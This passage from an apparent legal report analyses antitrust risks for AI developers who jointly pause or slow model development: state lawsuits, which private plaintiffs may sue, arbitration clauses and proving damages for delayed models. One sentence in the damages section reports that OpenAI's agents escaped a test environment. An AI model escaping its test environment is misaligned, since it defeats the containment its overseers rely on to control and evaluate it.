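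BlackRock and State Street are still defending the case, and in March 2026 they asked Kernodle to rule for them on some of the claims. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* quotes their argument that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties". The docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists the states' reply in April but no decision. The same objection would be weaker against a state suing on behalf of AI subscribers, who pay the developers directly, but it could defeat a state that claimed to represent everyone whose employer or doctor might have used a better model.

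Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025), a post by supporters of climate action, says the two sides in that case will gather evidence through 2027, when the case will be three years old. A state that sued over a six-month pause would almost certainly finish its case long after the pause ended, so it would mostly be arguing about money unless it won a temporary order at the start.

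Columbia Law School also sets out the managers' remaining defences. They can argue that buyers have alternatives to coal, such as natural gas, and that publicly traded companies cut output because they face more reputational pressure than private ones. The states quoted a climate group's document as though it required members to stop financing new coal projects immediately, but members could choose among five approaches, one of which set no deadline. Kernodle accepted the states' account for the purposes of the motion, but he can reject it once both sides have produced evidence.

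### Coal investors and AI developers

In choosing the legal test, Kernodle considered it decisive that the managers did not mine coal. He wrote that an agreement among competitors to reduce output in their own industry is illegal per se, but the states had alleged an agreement among investors to press companies in another industry to produce less. Because this was the first case of its kind, he chose the rule of reason.

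AI developers make the product that a pause would hold back, so they resemble the coal companies more than the managers. Kernodle was not deciding a case about producers, and his remark binds no other judge, but a state would certainly quote it. The developers would quote his reason for refusing to apply the per se rule, that courts should use it only for restraints they know well. A state would reply that courts have long experience with competitors who limit output, and that only the motive for a pause is new.

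Kernodle treated the managers' shared conviction as a motive to conspire, because they were more likely to change the coal companies' behaviour if they acted together. That reasoning might also hurt the developers, because leaders of AI companies have said publicly that slowing down works only if their rivals slow down too. Each developer could point to its own reason for acting, a sincere fear of AI, as the guitar makers did in the Ninth Circuit. But under Kernodle's reasoning, a state that sued in Texas might find it easier to allege an agreement than the subscribers will in California.

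The states could point to less coal and higher prices over three years, which is much better evidence of harm than anyone could offer today about AI. The managers dispute even this evidence, because the pandemic reduced demand in 2020 and output rose between then and 2022. An attorney general who sued over the September statements would have no fall in output to measure and could not yet claim damages.

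AI developers could adapt another argument from Columbia Law School, that antitrust law protects the supply of goods people buy, while a promise to reduce pollution limits a harmful by-product. Developers might describe an agreement not to release models that can help design pathogens in the same way, since few customers are paying for that ability and the companies could go on improving everything else. A halt to all training would be hard to describe this way, because it would also hold back the coding, writing and research abilities that subscribers pay for.

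Another recent lawsuit, like the managers' case, concerns a limit on energy production. Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico let most of it proceed. The plaintiffs, who include consumers, businesses and local governments, accuse oil producers of agreeing to slow shale drilling. Like AI developers, the defendants made the product themselves, but the plaintiffs say they slowed down to raise prices, an aim the developers would deny having.

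Michigan was less successful when it accused oil and gas companies of conspiring for decades to hold back the move to renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed the case because its allegations did not amount to valid antitrust claims, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*. A state would have a more straightforward case against AI developers because they would be delaying their own products. But Michigan's loss suggests that a judge may be sceptical of a state that seeks compensation for the late arrival of a better technology.

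### Whether a state will sue over the slowdown

No state attorney general appears to have announced an inquiry into the slowdown as of early December 2026, and Huamani's account of the subscribers' lawsuit mentions none. This is only weak evidence that the states are uninterested, because attorneys general often begin with confidential demands for documents, which they can make before filing a case. A state could read the working group's emails while the subscribers were still fighting a motion to dismiss.

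Republican attorneys general have the clearest legal reason to sue, because they brought the coal case and have argued that a good cause does not excuse an agreement to restrict output. Arnold & Porter also reports that Florida's attorney general began investigating in March 2025 whether the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting had colluded over environmental and social policies. If these officials ignored an AI pause, the asset managers in the coal case might ask why climate change was different.

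Economic interests could make attorneys general more or less likely to sue. Texas had blacklisted BlackRock over its environmental policies, but *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm regained the favour of Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. Leaders who want data centres may dislike an agreement to slow AI down, but they may also be reluctant to sue the companies that would use the centres. The states were still pursuing their lawsuit against BlackRock in the spring of 2026, even though the firm had regained favour in Texas. Most attorneys general win their own elections, so they do not have to follow the governor. Texas will have a new attorney general in January 2027, who may have different priorities.

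Democratic attorneys general may worry less about a slowdown than about a few powerful companies writing their own rules. An attorney general of either party might also see a gap in federal enforcement. States recently sued to block Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and settled for a package of concessions, according to Law360's *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*. A similar settlement could appeal to a state that wants AI developers to allow outside inspections and publish test results but does not want them to race.

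Several states sued AI companies in 2026, mainly over harm to users. In January, for example, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, accusing it of endangering children. These cases show that attorneys general are willing to sue AI companies, but they offer little evidence about antitrust. They may even make it awkward to sue over a pause, because an attorney general who had accused a developer of releasing a dangerous product too quickly would have to explain why it should not slow down with its rivals. The attorney general would probably argue, as subscribers would, that each company has to be careful on its own.

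Cost may affect an attorney general's decision to sue as much as politics does. Texas hired two private law firms for the coal case, and a suit against the largest AI companies would need economists and years of work. That expense would be easier to justify if the developers had visibly harmed residents, for example by raising subscription prices during a pause.

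## Rulings on which private plaintiffs may sue

Customers, competitors and suppliers can sue over a pause without waiting for an attorney general. But they must prove more than a violation and a loss, and many plaintiffs fail at this stage, as farmers and cities did when they sued the car makers over smog. The main tests come from the Supreme Court's decisions in Brunswick, Cargill, Associated General Contractors and Illinois Brick. In a suit over a pause, these tests favour plaintiffs who pay the developers directly.

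### Antitrust injury

In the 1960s many American bowling centres could not pay for equipment they had bought on credit from Brunswick, one of the two largest manufacturers. Brunswick took over some of these centres and kept them running. A competing operator sued, arguing that the law did not let such a large company acquire them. If the centres had closed, their bowlers would have gone to the competitor. A jury awarded it almost $2.4 million before trebling. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the competitor was not entitled to damages, because its complaint was that it had faced more competition. Plaintiffs must show antitrust injury, meaning a loss that is of the type Congress wanted to prevent and that results from what makes the conduct illegal.

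*Cargill v. Monfort* (1986) applied the same requirement to injunctions. Monfort, the fifth-largest American beef packer, sued to stop a merger of the second and third largest because it feared that the merged company would pay more for cattle and charge less for beef. The Court held that losing profit to a competitor's better prices is not antitrust injury. A plaintiff seeking only an injunction still has an easier task, because the loss need only be threatened. The Court added that some other limits on standing do not apply in these cases, because an injunction cannot make a defendant pay twice for the same harm.

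A subscriber's complaint about a pause fits these rulings well. If the pause is illegal, it is illegal because rivals stopped competing to improve their products, and that loss of competition leaves the subscriber with a worse product for the same money.

### Standing and the direct-purchaser rule

A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, but that alone is not enough to sue. In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), unions in California alleged that a contractors' association had pressed builders and landowners to hire non-union firms. The Supreme Court ruled that the unions could not sue, even though they alleged that the association had meant to harm them. It reasoned that they were neither customers nor competitors in the restrained market, and that the businesses under pressure could bring their own cases.

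Judges now consider how directly the agreement caused the loss, how speculative the loss is, whether someone closer to the harm is likely to sue, and whether several plaintiffs might recover the same money. The Ninth Circuit generally also expects a plaintiff to buy or sell in the restrained market, unless the plaintiff's loss is inseparable from the harm the defendants intended.

Customers seeking damages under federal law must also normally have bought directly from a company they accuse. The Court set this rule in *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977), in which the state and about 700 local bodies alleged that manufacturers had fixed the price of concrete blocks. The manufacturers had sold the blocks to masonry contractors, who worked for general contractors, who put up buildings for the public bodies. Only the masonry contractors, as the first buyers, could normally claim damages.

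The Court had already ruled in *Hanover Shoe* (1968) that a defendant cannot reduce a direct buyer's damages by proving that the buyer raised its own prices to cover the overcharge. If indirect buyers could also sue for damages, the defendant might pay twice, and judges would have to work out how much of the overcharge had reached each buyer. Indirect buyers can still ask for an injunction, at least in the Ninth Circuit, and many can claim damages under state law.

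### Subscribers, business customers and startups

Someone who subscribes on a developer's website clearly buys directly from the developer. A subscriber who signs up inside an iPhone app pays Apple, which takes a commission and passes the rest to the developer. In *Apple v. Pepper* (2019), the Supreme Court held that iPhone owners buy apps directly from Apple and could therefore sue it over its commission. AI developers could cite that ruling to argue that these subscribers are Apple's direct customers, not the developers'. The subscribers would answer that the developer sets the price and provides the service.

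This could affect quite a few people. Of the eleven ChatGPT users who sued Microsoft in October 2025, five paid $19.99 a month, the usual price in Apple's store, and six paid $20, the price on OpenAI's website (*Class Action Complaint*, Bathaee, Wolinsky, Dunne and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers planning a case over a pause would be wise to choose plaintiffs who paid on the website.

Companies that pay for access to a model, usually to build it into their own software, are also first buyers if they contract with the developer, but many buy through a cloud provider instead. If a company gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, the federal damages claim might belong to Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and might not want to sue it. A company that gets Claude through Google's cloud has a better claim over the alleged slowdown, because the subscribers accuse Google of taking part, and a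 buyer can sue a participant in the agreement if that participant sold to it directly.

Under *Hanover Shoe*, a startup that sells a product built on somebody else's model, such as the coding tool Cursor, can claim the whole overcharge on the access it bought, even if it passed the cost on to its customers. But many startups would care more about the profits they expected from a product that needed a better model than any on sale. That loss may be real, but nobody can know how well the missing model would have worked or whether a competitor would have built the same product first. A judge would probably allow the overcharge claim and reject the lost-profits claim.

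### Injury before any model is late

The Clayton Act gives damages only to people who have already lost something, so a subscriber who received every model on time has no loss for a court to treble. Even if the September statements have weakened the companies' incentive to invest, as the subscribers argue, customers lose nothing until the weaker incentive affects a product.

The Supreme Court said in *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1969) that a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show a significant threat of loss from a violation that is impending or likely to continue. Subscribers would therefore have to show that an agreement exists and will probably delay something they would use. It would be good evidence if a company cancelled a training run or postponed a release soon after the agreement. Without such evidence, a judge would have to infer both the agreement and its effect from the executives'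 public remarks.

Former customers have an extra problem because they would not use the next model anyway. Three of the people suing Microsoft had cancelled their subscriptions, and each told the court they would be interested in subscribing again if the conduct ended.

A ruling from the same California court suggests that subscribers do not always have to show a higher price. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Face Another Search Antitrust Case by Consumers* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin let search users' case proceed because they had plausibly alleged that they would have had more search engines to choose from without Google's agreements with browser and phone companies. Google does not charge for searches, so lost choice seems to have been enough at that stage. AI customers might argue that a pause had deprived them of models. But Google's agreements had been in force for years, and another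 judge had already found that Google held an illegal monopoly.

### The ChatGPT users' suit against Microsoft

The ChatGPT users' case against Microsoft is the closest test of the subscribers' theory. The users alleged that OpenAI had agreed to run its products only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and that Microsoft, which sells the competing assistant Copilot, kept OpenAI short of computing power. Like the slowdown subscribers, they said they had received less for the same monthly fee.

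According to the *Class Action Complaint*, OpenAI delayed GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it lacked chips, and at first sold it only to customers paying $200 a month. In March it limited how many images people could make. In June Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google, and the same day OpenAI cut the price software developers paid for one of its most advanced models by 80 per cent. The users sued under Section 1, California's Cartwright Act and the state's unfair competition law, and asked the court to consider separating Microsoft from its generative AI business.

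Microsoft filed two motions in December 2025, one of them to move the dispute to arbitration (Law360's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*). It called the users' case devoid of fact and economic sense. At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft argued that the alleged injury was indirect and speculative (Amy Miller 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). It said that the users had bought from OpenAI, which set its own prices. It also argued that the alleged agreement concerned cloud services, while the users claimed harm in the consumer AI market (TechRadar's *'A secret agreement': Microsoft urges judge to throw out claims it colluded*).

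In September 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Law360's summary doesn't include his reasoning. The word "trimmed" suggests that part of the case survived, most likely the claim under the unfair competition law, since the other two were antitrust claims. That claim would be worth much less to the users than an antitrust claim, because private plaintiffs can get injunctions and their money back under that law, but not treble damages.

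Some of Microsoft's arguments would not help the companies accused of slowing down, because their subscribers pay them directly and claim harm in the market where the companies compete. Microsoft's argument that the harm was speculative might help those companies a lot. The ChatGPT users lost their antitrust claim even though they could point to a delayed model and a sudden price cut, but judges often let plaintiffs try again. If Pitts thought the link between scarce computing power and a worse subscription was too uncertain, the slowdown subscribers' claim would be in danger too, because they cannot yet name a delayed model. If he dismissed the claim because Microsoft was mainly OpenAI's supplier, his ruling would hardly affect the slowdown subscribers.

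### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver makes each customer bring the claim alone. Together they can make an antitrust claim too expensive to be worth bringing. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), merchants showed that the expert evidence they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while none of them could win more than $38,549, even with damages tripled. The Supreme Court still enforced the waiver. Someone who pays $240 a year for a chatbot would have even less reason to bring a claim alone.

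OpenAI's terms require individual arbitration for most disputes, but new users can opt out within 30 days. At least in 2025, Anthropic's and Google's terms instead sent disputes with ordinary American customers to courts in California.

Customers may also escape terms that a company failed to show them properly. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* reports that in August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to move a privacy class action about Grok to Texas, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had given the user clear enough notice of the terms. The ruling concerned where the case should be heard, but an arbitration clause could fail for the same reason. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, raises the same question about ChatGPT and notes that the answer can decide whether a case proceeds as a million-person class action or as an individual,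 confidential arbitration.

Microsoft had no arbitration agreement with the ChatGPT users, so it tried to use OpenAI's. The Ninth Circuit generally lets an outsider enforce an arbitration clause only when the customer's claim depends on the contract containing it. In *Kramer v. Toyota* (2013), it refused to let Toyota use the arbitration clauses in its dealers' sales contracts. At the April hearing, Pitts wondered why he should consider OpenAI's terms at all.

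If other judges agree with Pitts, people who must arbitrate with OpenAI could still sue Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in court. Plaintiffs can collect the whole loss from any member of an illegal agreement, so ChatGPT subscribers could in principle recover everything from those three companies. Somebody who subscribes only to Claude could also sue OpenAI, whose terms they never accepted. The companies would reply that a complaint about getting too little from a ChatGPT subscription depends on the subscription contract. This argument is stronger than Microsoft's was, because OpenAI would be a party to the alleged agreement to make ChatGPT worse, and customers would be complaining about what OpenAI had promised them.

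Courts have also refused to enforce arbitration in other recent antitrust cases. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected Ticketmaster's clause because its procedure for handling thousands of similar claims was unfair to customers. Orrick's *District court denies motion to compel arbitration* (2025) describes a Massachusetts decision that let small merchants keep their case against a credit card network in court. But companies can rewrite their terms after such rulings, so developers may have stronger clauses by the time they agree to a pause.

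### Rivals outside the pause

A developer that kept working while the others paused would usually have no claim. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for two decades to take over the American market with low prices. They also objected to agreements limiting competition among those manufacturers, including a rule that each would sell to only five American distributors. The Supreme Court held that the Americans could not recover damages for an agreement to raise prices or limit output. Such an agreement may be illegal, but it helps competitors, who can charge more and win over dissatisfied customers. A developer outside a pause would also have time to catch up technically.

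The outsider might still lose sales, because developers that stopped training could use their spare computing power to offer their existing models more cheaply. In *Atlantic Richfield v. USA Petroleum* (1990), an independent petrol retailer complained that an oil company had conspired with its dealers to keep their prices low. The Court assumed that this was illegal per se but found no antitrust injury, because the prices were not alleged to be predatory and customers benefited from them. An AI company that lost customers to cheaper subscriptions during a pause would probably also fail to show antitrust injury.

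A boycotted competitor has a much better claim. Developers that paused would have a motive to organise a boycott, since one holdout could take their customers. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer said that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner after tests that were not objective, and that utilities then refused to supply gas to people who used it. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue. If developers and cloud companies agreed to deny computing power to any laboratory whose models had not passed a shared safety test, an excluded laboratory could make almost the same complaint. It could also object if the developers persuaded an evaluator not to test its models and customers required such a test.

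The per se rule does not cover every boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member, and the Court said the rule ordinarily applies only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The leading AI developers might well have that kind of power. According to an August 2025 estimate in the ChatGPT users' complaint, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Grok together have 78 per cent of the American consumer market, though that estimate is more than a year old. The holdout would also have to prove that its supplier had acted with others, since a chip maker or cloud company acting alone can usually choose its customers.

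A developer that joined a pause only because the others threatened to cut off its chips might sue for the profits it lost by pausing. In *Perma Life Mufflers* (1968), the Supreme Court let Midas dealers challenge restrictive agreements they had signed. Later courts have generally rejected claims by plaintiffs who were equally responsible for an agreement, so a developer that helped design the pause could not easily recover damages.

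### Excluded startups and new entrants

The smaller security firms left out of Project Glasswing could claim antitrust injury if they lost business to members that had access to Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model. They would also have to show that the members agreed to exclude them. The case would be weak if Anthropic alone chose the members, and much stronger if CrowdStrike and others helped keep competitors out.

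Recent rulings show that smaller technology companies can get past a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 a New York judge let Particle Health pursue monopoly claims against Epic Systems, a health-records company, because it had adequately alleged harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). Sensory, which makes technology that wakes a device when someone speaks to it, alleged that Google had harmed it in nearly a dozen markets, including general search and search advertising. In *Sensory Inc v Google LLC*, the court let only some of the claims proceed after Google challenged Sensory's standing and its definition of the markets. A startup excluded from a shared AI model should therefore focus on the market where it sells.

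A startup that has not begun selling must show that it intended and was prepared to enter the market. In *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), businessmen who wanted a second professional football team in Washington sued because the existing team's lease kept other teams out of the city's stadium. The D.C. Circuit considered their experience and finances, the practical steps they had taken and any contracts they had made. The Ninth Circuit uses similar criteria. A new laboratory might qualify if it had researchers, money and a cloud contract that collapsed under pressure from established developers, but a founder with only a business plan would not.

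### Suppliers, employees and shareholders

Courts seldom let suppliers sue over orders they lost only because their customers were doing less, and the First Circuit has described customers and competitors as the normal plaintiffs. Chip makers and data-centre companies might lose more money than anyone else during a pause, but they would be suppliers of this kind, since they neither compete in the market for AI models nor buy models.

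A supplier would have a better claim if the agreement directly limited what developers could buy from it. In *Mandeville Island Farms* (1948), the Supreme Court let a California sugar-beet grower sue refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for beets. A cap on each developer's chip purchases may be one of the easier ways to verify a pause, but it would restrain competition in the market where chip makers sell. A chip maker might still hesitate to sue its largest customers.

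Researchers who lost bonuses or jobs would have the same difficulty as other suppliers. In *Eagle v. Star-Kist Foods* (1987), crew members whose pay depended on the price of tuna could not sue canneries over an alleged scheme to hold that price down, because the boats' owners were the direct victims. Employees would have a direct claim if developers also agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit over such an agreement.

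Shareholders have almost no prospect of winning an antitrust case over their own losses. In *Loeb v. Eastman Kodak* (1910), an appeals court ruled against a shareholder in a company that Kodak had allegedly ruined, because the claim belonged to the company. Investors in a developer that paused would also have to explain how the developer was a victim of an agreement it had made. They could sue its directors under company law for approving illegal conduct, but any damages would normally go to the company.

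The table assumes that the plaintiffs can prove an agreement and that a court would find it illegal.

| Plaintiff | Likely obstacle | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers | Showing that the pause delayed a model; OpenAI's arbitration clause | Good after a clear delay, weak before one |
| Businesses that buy model access | Buying through a cloud provider outside the pause | Good if they bought from a participant |
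| Startups that build on a model | Speculative profits from unbuilt products | Fair for overcharges, poor for lost profits |
| Rivals free to compete | They usually gain from the pause | Very poor |
| Rivals that the developers boycotted or coerced | Proving that companies acted together against them | Good |
| Firms not yet in the market | Showing that they were prepared to enter | Poor without staff, funding and contracts |
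| Chip and data-centre suppliers | Their loss follows from the developers' reduced activity | Poor, but better if the agreement caps purchases |
| Employees | Others are more direct victims | Poor, unless the developers also restrict hiring |
| Shareholders | The claim belongs to the company | Very poor |

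## Proving and trebling damages for a delayed model

Paying subscribers have the best prospects of any private plaintiff, but they still have to show that a pause left them worse off and by roughly how much.

### The market without the agreement

Damages are the difference between what customers got and what they would have got in a market without the illegal agreement. Lawyers call this hypothetical market the but-for world. It is otherwise the same as the real market, so it still includes chip shortages, failed training runs and each company's own worries about safety.

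Courts want firm proof that the agreement caused the plaintiffs a loss, but accept a reasonable estimate of its size. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Story Parchment Company v. Paterson Parchment Paper Company* (1931). Three companies dominated the American market for parchment paper, and when Story entered it, they conspired to sell below cost. A jury awarded Story $65,000 before trebling, but an appeals court threw out the award as guesswork. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that companies whose wrongdoing makes a loss hard to measure should bear the risk of uncertainty.

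The appeals court had also assumed that the three companies would have cut their prices just as far if each had acted alone. The Supreme Court rejected this because the jury could find from the evidence that the conspiracy caused the cuts. AI developers could argue that each would have paused on its own, but if subscribers had good evidence against this, a judge would probably leave the question to the jury.

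In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the owners of a Chicago cinema proved that film distributors and competing cinemas had conspired to delay their access to popular films. Because nobody could know what the cinema would have earned with earlier access, the U.S. Supreme Court let the jury compare its takings before and after the scheme affected it. The Court said jurors may make a "just and reasonable estimate" from relevant data but may not guess.

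A before-and-after comparison would work less well for AI, because models improve quickly and unevenly, and a developer can go months without a major release for ordinary reasons. Subscribers might do better comparing the paused developers with one outside the pact that kept improving its models. The paused developers would reply that a company catching up can improve faster than the leaders, so its progress is weak evidence of how fast they would have improved.

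### Medicines kept off the market by agreement

The closest evidence on delayed products comes from the drug industry. A company that wants to sell a cheap generic copy of a medicine often has to fight the original maker's patents in court. Sometimes the original maker settles by paying the challenger to stay off the market until an agreed date. Since *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), courts have judged these payments under the rule of reason.

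AstraZeneca's heartburn drug Nexium brought in at least $3 billion a year in the United States between 2008 and 2014. In April 2008 the company settled its patent suit against Ranbaxy, a generic manufacturer, which agreed not to launch its version until 27 May 2014. In return, AstraZeneca promised not to sell its own generic during Ranbaxy's first 180 days on the market, and gave Ranbaxy manufacturing and distribution work. The buyers who later sued valued this compensation at up to $690 million.

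Those buyers, who included wholesalers, pharmacies and insurers, went to trial in 2014. The First Circuit's *In re Nexium (Esomeprazole) Antitrust Litigation* (2016) reproduces the questions the jurors answered. They found that AstraZeneca had market power, that it had made a large and unjustified payment, and that the settlement's harm to competition outweighed its benefits. But they answered no when asked whether AstraZeneca would otherwise have let Ranbaxy launch before 27 May 2014, and the buyers got nothing.

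The buyers had trouble proving that generic copies would have gone on sale earlier without the payment. In 2009 US regulators stopped reviewing Ranbaxy's application because of poor quality control at its Indian factory, and Ranbaxy still lacked approval when the agreed date arrived. Another generic manufacturer, Teva, did not start selling until February 2015. The buyers also had no adequate evidence that a court would have struck down AstraZeneca's patents, which could have kept the copies off the market even without a payment. The trial judge thought much of the testimony from their main witness on the date was "a priori rationalization". He excluded a study that used the stock market's reaction to the settlement to estimate an earlier date, because the method did not fit the question.

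The buyers appealed and lost. The FTC had filed a brief because the trial court had treated the absence of a loss as if it meant there was no violation, and the First Circuit agreed that violation and loss are separate questions. A jury could therefore find an AI pause illegal and still award subscribers nothing. Other plaintiffs could not use that finding against the developers, because the developers would have won the case.

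The Nexium questions also show where the relaxed standard of proof begins. The plaintiffs had to prove, as part of injury, that an earlier launch would have happened. The exact date was the next question, the fifth, which the jury never reached. Subscribers would similarly have to prove that a pause delayed some model they would have used. They could then estimate how many months the delay lasted and what each month was worth.

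Buyers of Provigil, a drug for sleep disorders, did much better. In 2005 and 2006 its maker, Cephalon, settled with four generic manufacturers, paid them more than $300 million in total and kept their copies off the market until 2012. Its chief executive said publicly that the deals had brought six more years of patent protection and $4 billion in sales that nobody had expected. In 2011 a federal judge ruled that the patent was invalid and that Cephalon had misled the patent office to get it. The ruling removed the obstacle that had helped AstraZeneca. In 2015 Cephalon and its new owner, Teva, agreed to pay wholesalers and other direct buyers $512 million. The payment counted towards the $1.2 billion that the FTC obtained the following month.

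The Provigil case settled, so no jury calculated the loss. Juries found for the drug makers in later trials over the painkiller Opana and over HIV medicines, which suggests that going to trial is a real risk for plaintiffs. The chief executive's boast probably helped the Provigil buyers a good deal, because he had said how long the delay was and what it was worth. AI subscribers would look for similar evidence in the developers' files, such as a release plan with a target month or a forecast of the revenue that a pause would postpone.

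### What nobody knows about a withheld model

A generic medicine has the same active ingredient as the original, and economists can predict from earlier launches how far the price will fall. The parties in a case like Nexium therefore argue mainly about when the generic would have launched. In a case about a delayed AI model, they would also have to argue about how good the model would have been and what it would have cost, because training runs sometimes produce disappointing models and a better model might have been more expensive.

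The developer might also have offered the model only to its highest-paying customers at first, as the ChatGPT users who sued Microsoft say OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Someone on a $20 plan would then have lost nothing in the early months. But subscribers could also use the price difference between the plans to estimate the value of the delay. Some people paid $200 a month partly to use the newest model sooner, so the difference is a rough clue to what early access is worth, although the more expensive plan included other benefits.

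The evidence would also depend on the type of pause. If developers agreed not to release models they had already trained, plaintiffs could demand the test results and perhaps the planned prices. If developers agreed not to train, there would be no model to examine. In either case, plaintiffs would have better evidence after the pause ended, because they could work backwards from the next model's quality and price.

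Customers can measure a loss more easily when the seller promised a definite quantity. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* plans describes a 2026 suit by Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C., who claims that the "5x" and "20x" plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month, deliver far less usage than their names advertise. The claim is unproven, and Anthropic declined to comment. If Kahn is right, an economist can compare the usage customers received with the advertised multiple. A subscriber who complains about a delayed model has no such number, unless the developer advertised a particular improvement by a particular month.

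Developers could also argue they would have waited anyway. OpenAI apparently had its own reasons for stopping training in September, after its agents escaped a test environment. If a jury thought a company would have held back a model because it failed the company's own safety tests, the subscribers could not attribute that delay to the agreement.

As a general defence, though, this conflicts with the usual argument for a joint pause, that no developer can stop alone without falling too far behind. Subscribers would quote the July statement to show that the agreement caused the delay. The more convincingly a developer explains why it needed the others to stop, the less credible its claim that it would have stopped without them.

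Developers could argue that, without the pause, they would have adopted lawful measures such as outside testing, which would also have taken some months. The Nexium jurors similarly had to imagine a settlement without the improper payment, rather than no settlement at all. Developers might add that the withheld model was so dangerous that they would have had to withdraw it soon after release. A judge who had excluded safety evidence on liability might admit some of it on damages, because it affects what customers would have received.

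### Proof for millions of subscribers at once

The subscribers' claims are too small to bring individually, and Levine notes that no judge had certified a class in the slowdown suit by 3 October. To get damages for a class, the plaintiffs must persuade the judge that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. In practice, they need an economist who can show, with evidence common to the class, that the agreement hurt its members, and a method of calculating damages that works for all of them.

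In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), more than two million cable television subscribers around Philadelphia claimed that Comcast had swapped territories with other cable companies and that this had raised prices in four ways. The trial judge let the class pursue only one of these theories, that the swaps had discouraged new companies from building competing networks. But the subscribers' economist had calculated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with those in a market free of all four problems. The Court ruled, five to four, that the class could not go ahead on that calculation because it did not isolate the loss from the one remaining theory.

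AI subscribers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they claimed that developers had agreed to slow training, delay releases and share confidential test results, and the judge accepted only the claim about releases. An estimate of the subscribers' total losses would then be useless. The economist would have to separate the effects of the agreed delay from those of slower training and of any pause that a company had chosen on its own.

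The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been fairly receptive to statistical proof. In *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), buyers of canned tuna relied on an economist who pooled data from many purchases and estimated that a price-fixing cartel had raised prices by about 10 per cent. The tuna companies' expert said the data did not show a loss for 28 per cent of the direct buyers. The full court upheld certification of the class. It held that a jury could reasonably use the pooled estimate to find that all or nearly all buyers had overpaid, and that a class may include more than a handful of people who turn out to have lost nothing. The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a class may include uninjured members in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding the question.

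Unlike tuna buyers, most subscribers to one service pay the same published price for the same models. But a programmer might have gained a lot from a better model, while someone who asks for recipes might not have noticed it. The plaintiffs would answer that the court should measure the market price of what everybody lost, not how much each person would have enjoyed it. Economists often estimate such prices with surveys that ask people to choose between imaginary products with different features and prices. The Ninth Circuit has accepted this method in consumer cases, but people may struggle to price a model they have never used.

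The slowdown suit is also difficult because its proposed class combines the customers of four companies, each with its own training plans and therefore its own but-for world. A judge might split the class into four, which would be manageable, but an economist's proof of a delay at two companies would then not help customers of the other two.

### Trebling, fees and the time to sue

Trebling applies even if the developers acted in good faith. Congress has reduced damages for a leniency applicant that helps the plaintiffs and for research ventures registered with the government. Judges do not normally tell jurors about trebling, because jurors might lower the award to offset it. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), foreign governments that buy subscriptions can normally recover only their actual loss.

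Plaintiffs wait a long time for damages and get little interest on them. A judge may add simple interest from the date the defendant received the complaint, but only on the untripled sum and only if that is just in the circumstances, for example because the defendant deliberately delayed the case.

An award of legal fees can exceed the damages. In 1986 a jury found that the National Football League had illegally harmed a smaller league, the United States Football League, but awarded only $1. The court trebled this to $3 and ordered the NFL to pay more than $5 million for the other side's lawyers. Subscribers who proved a tiny loss from a pause could likewise leave the developers with a large bill, whereas the Nexium buyers, who proved no loss, got no fees. Defendants who win do not recover their own fees.

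Subscribers could more easily meet the four-year time limit that defeated AMF's claim against the car makers. The Supreme Court explained in *Klehr v. A. O. Smith* (1997) that each sale at an inflated price starts a new period for the loss on that sale, so a subscriber who pays monthly would probably have four years from each payment. The Court also held in *Zenith v. Hazeltine* (1971) that if a future loss is too speculative to prove when the violation happens, the period for that loss starts only when the plaintiff suffers it. Subscribers could therefore wait until the pause was over and they knew more about the delayed model, though by then they would have little reason to ask for an injunction.

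### One developer can owe everything

A developer that had to pay the whole judgment, including the losses on its competitors' sales, could not make the others contribute. The rule comes from *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). A construction company had sued Texas Industries over concrete prices in New Orleans, and Texas Industries tried to make the other concrete companies the buyer suspected share any damages. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. It reasoned that Congress had created treble damages to punish and deter, with no sign that it wanted to reduce the penalty for wrongdoers, and left any change to Congress.

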